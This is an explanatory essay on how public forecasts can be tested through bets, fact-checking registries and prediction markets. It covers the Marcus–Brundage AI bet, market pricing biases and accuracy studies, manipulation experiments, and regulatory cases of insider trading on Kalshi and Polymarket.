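If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if he has a 10/11 (about 91%) chance of winning. Marcus could find the bet attractive even if he thought AI had a 90% chance of passing. The terms therefore include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. If AI falls short, the result will count heavily against Brundage's stated confidence, but much less against a forecast of 60%.

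The bet also depends heavily on taste. Even if AI manages the other seven tasks, Brundage needs at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks to win. A panel acceptable to both men will decide, with "broad discretion". It must judge whether each task was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had tried it. The mathematics task was revised after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. It now requires success on 20 papers out of 20, but one limit is listed as "TBA".

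Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins their bet, so the loser mainly gives up the choice of charity and some reputation. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to the current odds.

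Long Bets could not have hosted this wager on the same terms, because it requires equal stakes. Its charges also discourage people who are only moderately confident. Suppose two people stake $1,000 each for ten years and the money grows by 7% a year. After the foundation takes half the growth, the winner's charity gets about $2,967. A person who invested $1,000 for the same charity would have about $1,967 to give. Betting gives the charity more on average only if the bettor is at least 66% sure of winning, even before the $50 fee. Two people who are each 60% sure of opposite outcomes therefore have no financial reason to bet, even though they disagree.

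### Musk's silence

In 2022 Elon Musk predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, recount how the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. For Musk to win, AI would have to pass three of five tests, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet, but Musk did not reply.

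Marcus offered Musk another bet in 2024, on Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. According to Marcus, an investor named Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not take the bet, which he would have lost.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. But Musk may have stayed silent for other reasons. He may have thought the tests didn't match what he meant by AGI, especially the kitchen test, which depends on robots. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet. Musk also had almost nothing to gain, since half a million dollars is trivial to him, as Wadhwa and Marcus pointed out, and accepting would have given a critic more attention.

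Suppose someone like Musk ignores 98% of public challenges when he believes his forecast and 99% when he doesn't. His silence then lowers the odds that he was sincere by only about 1%. Refusing to bet is even weaker evidence that the forecast is wrong, because sincere people make bad forecasts too. Marcus could have learned more by asking Musk to state a probability or write his own test for the forecast. If Musk had refused that too, Marcus still wouldn't have known whether he was sincere, but he would have known that Musk was unwilling to let anyone grade the forecast.

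An ordinary bet doesn't work for someone who expects AI to cause human extinction, because they could never collect if they were right. A sceptic would have to pay them first and get the money back, with a premium, if the agreed date passed safely.

### What fact-checking does to politicians

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), Nyhan and Reifler describe an experiment they ran before the 2012 election with 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local partner. They sent a random third of the legislators three rounds of letters about how a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election, with examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest got nothing.

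PolitiFact or the news media questioned the accuracy of 5 legislators in the warned group (1.3%) and 22 of the others (2.8%). The warned group's rate was less than half the others', but the difference amounts to only about six people, since the others' rate would have produced about 11 cases in the warned group. Nyhan and Reifler used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and got a *p*-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

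The warned legislators did not get less press coverage or publish fewer web pages, so the letters apparently didn't silence them. They may still have made fewer specific claims, but Nyhan and Reifler did not test this. A later study, the University of Macau's *Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (2023), tested a similar warning using legislators' tweets around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial and found "limited evidence" of any effect, according to its abstract.

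In *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2026), Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio tested how 55 mid-ranking Italian members of parliament responded to real fact-checks, including whether they became evasive. The experiment ran for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, the researchers randomly picked one politician who had said something false the week before, and Italy's main political fact-checker published a verdict and tagged the politician on Twitter. These ten politicians averaged 0.67 false statements a week before the checks. Afterwards the number fell by 0.38 relative to the other politicians, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. The number of correct statements barely changed.

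Part of that fall would have happened anyway. A politician picked just after making a false statement will often make fewer false statements the next week, and politicians who were eligible but not picked also improved, though by less than half as much. When the comparison was limited to eligible politicians, the effect was 0.27. This is probably the better estimate, although it is still based on ten people.

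Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that the politicians replaced false statements with silence or with unverifiable ones, but their averages are better evidence of silence. Before the checks, the ten politicians made about 52 statements a week, of which fewer than two were verifiable. The total then fell by about 6.5, which is only marginally significant, and the number of verifiable statements fell by about 0.4. These figures imply that the unverifiable share rose from 96.7% to 97.1%. The politicians therefore became slightly vaguer on average without adding vague statements, mostly because they made fewer verifiable ones.

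The effect was at least as large among politicians who had received a bad verdict in the previous year. Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that each new verdict may do more damage than the last. If so, a registry that keeps all a speaker's results on one page might have more influence than scattered news stories.

Both experiments probably overstate how much a registry would affect famous forecasters. Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because one bad story makes up a larger share of their coverage than of a member of Congress's, and Musk gets more coverage than either. The Italian verdicts also came within about a week, while the verdict on a five-year forecast comes after five years, when the speaker may have left office. Forecasters can also avoid a verdict more easily, by keeping the bold claim and leaving out the date.

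### Do audiences punish confident mistakes?

Registries depend on listeners trusting someone less after a confident mistake. Experiments suggest that listeners do so if they learn of the mistake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that confidence helped accurate advisers, while confident but inaccurate ones lost credibility. But when feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, people went back to trusting whoever sounded most confident. This is the best argument for registries, since most listeners will never search old transcripts but might look up a forecaster's name in a registry.

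How a speaker expresses confidence also affects whether people penalize them for performing badly. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed through manner. According to The Ladders, participants judged potential partners by their text messages or on video. Before learning how well the partners had performed, participants preferred the confident ones in both cases. After learning that all the partners had performed badly, they ranked those who had written confidently below those who had written modestly. But they still preferred those who had seemed confident on video by speaking calmly and loudly and keeping eye contact.

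Meikle attributes this to plausible deniability, because people can't quote a speaker's tone of voice. Medical Xpress (2018) reports his example of Kenneth Adelman, a former US official whose prediction that the Iraq war would be a "cakewalk" left him almost no room for excuses. A registry stores words, so it can record Adelman's confidence but will miss that of a speaker who says "we'll see great progress" in a completely assured tone.

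Wanting to look accurate can also make experts less informative. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show with a model that experts who care about seeming well informed usually have a reason not to report everything they know. Suppose recessions happen in 10% of years and an economist has a private indicator that is right 80% of the time. If it points to recession this year, the chance of one is (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. An economist who expects the public to count only hits and misses is safer predicting no recession, like everyone else, so listeners never learn that the risk has roughly tripled. A registry that records probabilities and uses a proper scoring rule gives the economist a reason to say 31%.

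### Changing one's mind

Forecasting tournaments may change people's opinions as well as their probability estimates. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported in 2019 that participants came to hold more moderate political views and to see their opponents as more moderate. One plausible reason is that a forecaster who must choose between 60% and 75% has to think about how the other side could be right. However, the participants were volunteers who had no audience to retain, and most of the pundits Tetlock invited to a tournament refused. Moderate views are also not necessarily more accurate, as the superforecasters' cautious estimates of AI progress showed.

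Public figures sometimes revise a forecast before events force them to. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers, published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason he gave was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, so the case is not evidence that registries or bets change minds. But he stated both his old view and his new one, which most people don't do when they change their minds. A registry should keep both forecasts, with their dates, since the earlier one may still prove better.

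## Can prediction markets test what public figures say?

A public figure can ignore a bet, as Musk ignored Marcus's, but can't stop strangers from trading on whether a forecast will come true. In a prediction market, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A No share does the reverse. If Yes shares trade at 20 cents, the price implies roughly a 20% chance that the event will happen. People can then compare the public figure's claim with a dated forecast that has written criteria and a judge to decide the outcome.

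Suppose an executive says an event is 90% likely, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 20 cents. If the executive believes the forecast, they should expect each share to pay 90 cents on average, a profit of 70 cents. The executive may have good reasons not to buy, including insider-trading rules, but anyone else who believes the forecast has the same opportunity. If the price stays near 20 cents while plenty of shares are for sale, few people with money to spare believe the forecast.

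After the deadline, a grader can score both forecasts. If the event happens, the executive's Brier score is 0.01 and the market's is 0.64. If it doesn't, the executive's is 0.81 and the market's is 0.04. The grader should also note the price just before the executive spoke, because traders hear public claims and may respond to them. If the price rose only from 19 cents to 20 that day, traders learned almost nothing new from the claim.

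### Why a price isn't quite a probability

Money in a long contract can't earn a return elsewhere. If a contract pays $1 in five years if an event happens, and a safe investment pays 4% a year, someone who is 90% sure of the event should pay at most 0.90/1.04⁵, or about 74 cents. At 20 cents, the same person would expect a return of about 35% a year, so the wait doesn't explain why believers don't buy the shares.

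The wait matters much more to people whose beliefs are close to the price. Someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance expects a No contract, which costs 80 cents, to pay 90 cents on average. But a gain of 10 cents over five years is only about 2.4% a year, less than the safe investment pays. Similarly, anyone who puts the chance between about 3% and 24% would expect to earn more from the safe investment than from either side of a 20-cent contract. The price is therefore good evidence against the executive's 90%, but it doesn't show whether the chance is 5% or 20%.

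*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the extreme example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a "No" share cost about 96 cents. A buyer would have earned about 4.2% for locking up money for most of the year, which is an ordinary return, so the price did not necessarily mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

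These costs tend to push long-range prices towards 50 cents, because correcting a mispricing takes more money on one side than the other. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) summarises a study of 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade, which put the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, started paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket followed in 2025 for selected long contracts. Too few long contracts have settled since then to measure the effect, so Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added a bias of only 0.72 points, and paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. The simulated traders may have been more patient and consistent than people, so the real bias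 is probably larger.

Interest of 4% may not be enough to attract people who expect AI to transform the economy, since they can buy shares in chipmakers instead. Someone who expects those shares to return 15% a year should pay at most 45 cents for a five-year contract they think is 90% likely to pay $1. The people who most strongly believe an executive's forecast about AI may therefore be the least willing to bet on it in a prediction market.

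Several smaller gaps apply even to short contracts:

- **Fees.** Until April 2025, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 0.07 × *P*(1 − *P*) dollars a share, where *P* is the price. That is about 1.1 cents on a 20-cent share.
- **Thin trading.** Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, show a Kalshi inflation market from May 2025 in which Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72. A seller of Yes would have received only 28 cents, so the price was anywhere from 28 to 32. Only $33.60 worth of Yes shares was available at 32 cents.
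- **Risk aversion.** People who dislike risk stop buying before the price reaches their own estimate, and wealthy traders move the price more than poor ones. In a simple model by the economist Charles Manski, a 20-cent price is consistent with an average belief anywhere from 4% to 36%. Under other assumptions about how people bet, the price equals the average belief.
- **Long shots.** Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of Kalshi contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. A bold claim that trades at 5 cents is probably less than 5% likely.

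### How accurate are the prices?

Prediction markets do well on economic figures that come out within a few months. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi with professional forecasters. About 150 days before the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, Kalshi's forecasts were about as accurate as those in the New York Fed's survey. Its forecasts of headline inflation were better than the consensus of economists polled by Bloomberg, and its forecasts of core inflation and unemployment were about as good. These figures are well defined and released often, unlike most of what executives predict about technology.

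Prediction markets had a well-known success in the 2024 American election. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored daily forecasts of the presidential race. Four large betting markets had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better), while three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But everyone was forecasting the same event, and Donald Trump won all seven battleground states, so any forecaster who leaned towards him did well everywhere. Kalshi also scored better than two poll-based models in 19 Senate races, though a trader who used those models to bet against Kalshi would have roughly broken even. In 24 House districts, where people had traded less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model did better than Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

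A broader study of the same election, Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?*, is less favorable to the markets. It examined more than 2,500 of them from the last five weeks of the campaign. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a small exchange with tight betting limits, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges listed different questions, so this doesn't prove that PredictIt's traders were better. More worryingly, identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, so a grader comparing a politician's claim with "the market" would have had to choose which price to use.

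Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The table gives the results for Kalshi.

| Topic | Average gap between price and frequency (percentage points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11.7 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | 2.2 | 0.160 |
| Finance | 1.6 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 1.6 | 0.172 |
| Sports | 0.8 | 0.185 |
| Crypto | 0.7 | 0.174 |

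Political contracts have the worst calibration but the best Brier score. Their prices separated likely events from unlikely ones very well but were too close to 50 cents. By Le's estimate, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before settlement had about an 83% chance of paying out. Part of this miscalibration may come from one election, because Le gives more weight to heavily traded contracts, and Trump's were near 62 cents on election evening before they paid out in full. Polymarket shows the same pattern, but its traders were betting on the same race.

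Prediction markets are less accurate the further they are from settlement. In Gebele and Matthes's Polymarket sample, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.032 in the last 30 days and 0.107 more than 180 days out. Both scores overstate accuracy, because the sample includes only markets where one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and the price didn't later reverse sharply. Correcting for money locked up until settlement improved the long-range score by less than 1%, so most of the extra error came from uncertainty about the events.

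Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) finds that higher trading volume went with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but not in shorter ones. Bürgi and colleagues, who looked only at the last ten days of trading, also found little benefit from volume beyond the least-traded fifth of contracts. Heavy trading is therefore most important for testing executives' long-range forecasts, but markets on those forecasts seldom attract it.

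### Asking forecasters instead

Organisers can also ask people for probabilities and combine the answers, without any trading. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade or to state probabilities on 261 geopolitical events. The market beat a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the most accurate forecasts came from teams, once an algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. Prices also leave out some of what traders know. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) also asked traders for their own probabilities, and combining those with the prices worked better than using the prices alone.

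Prediction markets may not need real money to be accurate. Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* (2026) rates the company's play-money market as accurate as Kalshi and Polymarket, though Hypermind has an obvious interest in that result.

For a five-year claim about AI, polling forecasters is more practical than running a market because nobody has to lock up money. The forecasters' estimate may still be a poor benchmark, since even the superforecasters expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. A grader could publish both the market price and the forecasters' estimate, and treat a large gap between them as a sign that neither is reliable.

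### Few markets on what executives say about AI

Asterisk's audit of Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026 found 184 markets that test claims by political or business leaders, with $173 million in trading. Two-thirds of that money was on speculation about the Epstein files, and most of the rest concerned Trump. A few of these markets were informative. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed Trump's talk of striking Iran's nuclear sites, while traders gave strikes that week a 58% chance. It later emerged that American bombers were already on their way.

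AI gets little attention by comparison. The audit found a few dozen AI markets with $25 million in trading, compared with $3.8 billion on risks such as wars and bank failures. The AI money was on which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version settles this by Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. That tells a reader very little about whether AI will automate research or replace office workers. (The audit's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with these markets.)

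Exchanges have a commercial reason to prefer questions that resolve quickly, because traders can bet the same money again every week and pay new fees. Loose definitions also make prices hard to interpret. A trader betting on Musk's "anything digital" forecast has to predict both the technology and how a judge will read "anything", so a price of 30 cents could mean that traders doubt the technology or that they expect a strict judge.

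An exchange could break such a claim into smaller ones that settle sooner, such as whether an AI system will complete a named set of office tasks by June. Traders' money would be tied up for only months, and readers could follow the results as they came in. But unless the executive had agreed to the tasks beforehand, he or she could say the forecast was about something else.

### Markets on what a policy would do

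Officials often forecast the effects of a decision, as in "this rule will prevent accidents". Traders can bet on such a claim in a conditional market. One contract pays $1 if there is an accident after the government adopts the rule, and traders get their money back if the rule isn't adopted. A second contract covers accidents without the rule. The difference between the two prices gives an estimate of the rule's effect, but that estimate can have the wrong sign.

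Suppose an AI system poses either a grave danger or a mild one, with equal probability. The government will find out which before it decides, but traders don't know yet.

| | Grave danger | Mild danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the government adopts the rule | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident with the rule | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of an accident without it | 30% | 4% |

The rule reduces the chance of an accident from 30% to 20% if the danger is grave, and from 4% to 2% if it isn't. But the government is more likely to adopt the rule when the danger is grave. If the government adopts it, there is an 80% chance that the danger is grave, so the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 16%. If the government doesn't adopt it, there is a 20% chance that the danger is grave, so the chance of an accident is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4%, or about 9%. Well-informed traders would therefore price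 the contract for accidents with the rule at 16 cents and the contract for accidents without it at 9, and a careless reader would conclude that the rule causes accidents. The same problem would have affected a market on Kristof's claim about the Iran deal, since Congress would have been more likely to kill the deal if Iran had been caught cheating.

If the government decided by coin toss, the prices would be in the right order, at 11 cents with the rule and 17 without it. Few governments would decide on a safety rule that way. They could randomise a small share of decisions and settle bets only on those, but traders would then usually get their money back and so have little reason to study the question.

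In a decision market, officials commit in advance to following the prices. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government based on this principle, in 2000. If officials ignore what they learn privately, the problem in the example goes away. But the market for the rejected policy never settles, so nobody finds out whether its price was right. Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but Asterisk reports that decision-makers haven't taken them up.

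### Markets inside companies

Employees often know that a product will be late before the chief executive says so in public. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal markets where staff traded on matters such as sales and launch dates. The markets were at Google, Ford and an anonymous "Firm X", which the paper's 2013 version identifies as Koch Industries. Although the markets had few traders, small rewards and participants with a stake in how their projects looked, they beat the companies' own experts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. That gain is useful but modest, equivalent to cutting a typical ten-week error to about 8.7 weeks.

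The prices were also biased. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of Google, found that prices were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's stock was rising. New employees were more likely to take the optimistic side. An outsider who saw such a market give a product a 60% chance of arriving on time should probably have assumed the chance was lower.

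The companies stopped running the markets despite the accuracy gain, as Hanson pointed out in a comment that Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports. There is little direct evidence of why. Thin trading and weak rewards make a market hard to keep going, but managers also have reasons to dislike an accurate one. If a contract on a project finishing on time trades at 20 cents, colleagues have reason to doubt a manager who says it is on schedule, and the manager can't later claim that nobody saw the delay coming. The price could also embarrass a chief executive who has told investors that the project is on schedule. Google tried again in 2020 with a new internal market. Its creator, who wrote the Asterisk audit, included entertaining questions to attract users.

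## How can prediction markets be manipulated?

People use the word "manipulation" for four problems with prediction markets. Traders can buy or sell to push the price where they want it. They can trade on a secret that they had a duty to keep. They can bet on an event and then cause it, or they can dispute how the contract is settled. Pushing the price makes it less accurate, while trading on a secret usually makes it more accurate but harms the other traders and whoever needed the secret kept.

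### Pushing the price

Suppose a minister has forecast that a railway will open on time, and a contract on the opening trades at 50 cents. Her supporters could buy shares to raise the price and make her forecast look more credible. Politicians have bet on themselves for this reason, and researchers have studied suspected attempts in early twentieth-century American election markets, a 1999 Berlin state election and the 2012 US presidential race. These cases show that people try to manipulate prices, but not whether they succeed, because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise.

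Economists mostly expected the effect of manipulative bets to fade within hours, since other traders can easily profit from a price that is too high. In a 1998 study, Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment and got a different result. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups on Manifold, a site where users traded in a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations. In one group they bought Yes shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought No shares until it fell by five, and they left the third alone. The average gap between the pushed-up and pushed-down markets started at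 about 10 points. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points on the last figure. In markets still open after 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points.

Some kinds of market resisted better than others. The table shows how much of the push had disappeared after a week.

| Markets compared | Push undone in the first kind | Push undone in the second kind | *p*-value of the difference |
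|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous day, or none | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus, or not | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| More traders, or fewer | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More comments, or fewer | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Higher total volume, or lower | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the comparison by recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These characteristics were also not assigned at random, so busy markets may differ from quieter ones in other ways. But all five differences are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted from a model.

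In that model, pushes last partly because traders treat the price as information. A trader who believed an event was 50% likely, saw a price of 55% and gave the price a weight of 0.4 would move to 52%. If everyone trusted the price completely, a push would never fade. An outside estimate, such as one from Metaculus, gives traders another source of information. Pushes can also last when nobody learns from the price, because traders dislike risk and have limited money. In a simulation with 11 such traders, only about 40% of the push disappeared.

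The markets in the experiment were small, with 27 traders on average. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out any market where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 units of play money (worth $2). In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets with a currency redeemable for dollars, they pushed prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap again shrank but did not disappear over the six days for which they had full data. They suspect that pushes would last longer in very large markets, where undoing one is expensive and a big trade looks well informed. Nobody has tested this, and their finding that busier markets recovered faster makes it doubtful.

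### What a push costs

Manifold sets prices by a formula, so the cost of moving a price is easy to calculate. In the formula's simplest version, the constant product rule, an automated trader holds a pool of Yes and No shares. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool. When someone spends *x* units on Yes, the trader adds *x* new shares of each kind to the pool, then gives the buyer enough Yes shares to return the product of the Yes and No share counts to its old value.

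Suppose the pool holds 100 shares of each kind, so the price is 50% and the product is 10,000. After the purchase it holds 100 + *x* No shares and 10,000/(100 + *x*) Yes shares. For the price to be 55%, the ratio of No to Yes shares must be 0.55/0.45, which gives

(100 + *x*)² = 10,000 × 0.55/0.45, so *x* ≈ 10.6.

The cost grows in proportion to the reserves. It would be about 106 units with 1,000 shares of each kind, and about 10,600 units with 100,000.

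Of the 10.6 units spent, the manipulator should expect to lose only about half a unit, because they receive about 20.1 Yes shares, which are worth 10.05 units on average if the event really has a 50% chance. Moving the price from 50% to 90% takes 200 units, of which they should expect to lose about 67. The minister's supporters could therefore add a few points to the price of her railway contract very cheaply, but making a doubtful forecast look nearly certain would cost them a lot, even if no one traded against them.

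Kalshi has no such pool. Its traders post offers, and a manipulator has to buy up all those between the current price and the target price. In a market as thin as Kalshi's on inflation in May 2025, that would have been cheap too.

Small manipulations of the price matter little when a grader is checking an executive's claim of 90% against a price of 20 cents, because 25 cents would lead to the same conclusion. They matter more when the claim is close to the price, or when journalists report a five-point change as news. Graders can protect themselves by using an average price over several weeks and recording how much money it would have taken to move that average.

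### Why manipulators failed in the laboratory

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published a laboratory experiment in 2006 in which some traders had an incentive to distort the price. The manipulators did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders compensated by changing the terms on which they would accept offers. Hanson and Oprea later used a theoretical model to argue that a manipulator can improve accuracy. Their reasoning was that others can profit by trading against someone who trades for reasons other than profit, which gives them a reason to study the question.

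This result conflicts less with the Manifold experiment than it seems to, because it concerns accuracy, while Rasooly and Rozzi measured whether prices moved. They found lasting price changes, but the expected harm to accuracy was small. Because they pushed prices up or down at random, the Brier score should worsen on average by only the square of the price change, or 0.0025 at first and less than 0.001 after 60 days. An experiment with a few laboratory markets could not detect a loss of accuracy that small.

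The settings also differed in how easily traders could spot manipulation. Traders can compensate only for manipulation they suspect, and a Manifold user who sees a price rise by five points can't tell whether a manipulator or a well-informed person caused it. Participants in laboratory markets are typically students with simple clues about something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn, so they have a firmer basis for rejecting a strange price. Contracts on what AI will do in five years are at the opposite extreme, because traders have little to judge the price against and few of them are watching.

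### The Policy Analysis Market

Fear of manipulation helped stop the best-known government experiment with prediction markets before it began. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a Policy Analysis Market for trading on political and military developments in the Middle East. Hanson helped design the market, which the Pentagon cancelled in July 2003, a day after two senators publicly attacked it.

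Critics feared that terrorists would place misleading trades to draw attention away from their real targets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that a market with few participants could give "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when terrorists would strike, so much of the alarm concerned contracts that nobody had proposed. Stiglitz's warning about thin markets has held up better. When prices on Manifold were deliberately pushed, the markets with fewer traders reversed only 17% of the change within a week. Such a price could have misled an intelligence agency that moved guards because of it, though it would have done little harm if the agency had treated it as one clue among many.

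### Trading on secrets

In a mention market, people bet on whether a named person will say a given word at a given event. Whoever has the script has the best information. In July 2026, *Officials probe whether White House teleprompter operator profited off Trump's words* (Allyn, 2026) described the first known investigation of suspected insider trading on a prediction market from inside the White House. The suspect was Gabriel Perez, who ran President Trump's teleprompter.

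The case ended in a settlement on August 28. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator that oversees Kalshi, found that Perez had read Trump's remarks about an hour before Trump delivered them and bet on the words in them. According to The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026), he agreed to give up $107,539 in profits, pay a $65,000 penalty and stay off CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. He did not admit the findings. GRIP's *President’s teleprompter fined for Kalshi trades* reports that one of the markets he traded was on Trump's address to the World Economic Forum. The Block dates the trading from December 2025 to March 2026, but the Reuters reporter Renshaw says it ended in February.

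Perez's penalty was small compared with the profits, partly because the CFTC cut it by about 40% for his cooperation. If only the money mattered, anyone who thought their chance of getting caught was below 62% would expect to profit from trades like these. Perez also left his job, though a White House official would not say whether he resigned or was fired, according to Fortune (2026).

Bets that exploit military secrets are more serious because those secrets protect lives. Federal prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, made more than $409,000 by using classified information to bet on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Launches Investigation Into Insider Trading on Prediction Market Platforms* (2026) describes this indictment and a *New York Times* investigation that found suspiciously timed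 bets by more than 80 Polymarket users, some placed only hours before undisclosed American and Israeli operations against Iran.

Timing alone doesn't prove that these users had inside information. When thousands of people bet on whether a country will be attacked, some will happen to buy just before an attack, and an investigator who works backwards from the attack will find them. Repeated success by one account would be stronger evidence, and a link between its owner and the military would be stronger still.

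These cases also weaken one argument for trusting prediction markets. If some of the traders who predicted the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 knew about the plans, the price was accurate because of inside information that traders won't have on most other questions, such as whether AI will replace office workers by 2030.

Insiders can know a lot about the outcomes of AI contracts that attract money, such as which company will have the top model next month. Prosecutors have charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, over Polymarket bets that earned about $1.2 million, The Block reports. They allege that the bets, which were on Google's annual search rankings, relied on the company's private data. Staff at an AI company similarly have private knowledge of its release dates.

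### Betting on one's own conduct

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call on October 30, 2025, by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong later described his remark as a spontaneous joke, and no regulator appears to have accused him of trading. But he had settled several contracts in a few seconds at no cost to himself, and anyone he had told beforehand could have profited.

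In February 2026 Kalshi offered a contract on whether the former congressman George Santos would attend the State of the Union address, and Santos traded on it himself. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes his trades and posts as set out in the CFTC's order. Santos bought Yes shares from February 12 and then asked his followers on X whether he should wear a "muted or serious suit" or a "bedazzled one". The price rose and he sold. On February 23 he complained about his journey, and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes after that he started buying No shares. On the day of the speech he wrote that he was watching it on an airport television, and he sold his No shares at a profit.

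Santos gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. He settled without admitting wrongdoing, and Foley's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) quotes his lawyer saying that he chose to avoid costly litigation. The case was the CFTC's first manipulation case involving a prediction market. The CFTC presumably didn't charge him with insider trading because his travel plans were his own information, so he hadn't taken them from anyone else. An aide who had traded on the same plans could have faced that charge.

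Kalshi's rules are much stricter than the law. They ban trading by anyone with influence on the event, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Under this rule, Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and suspended the candidate for five years for trading on the race.

Under the same rule, a chief executive who says that a product will launch by June can't buy a Kalshi contract on the launch, even if the forecast is sincere. The executive's failure to bet there is therefore not evidence that they doubt the forecast.

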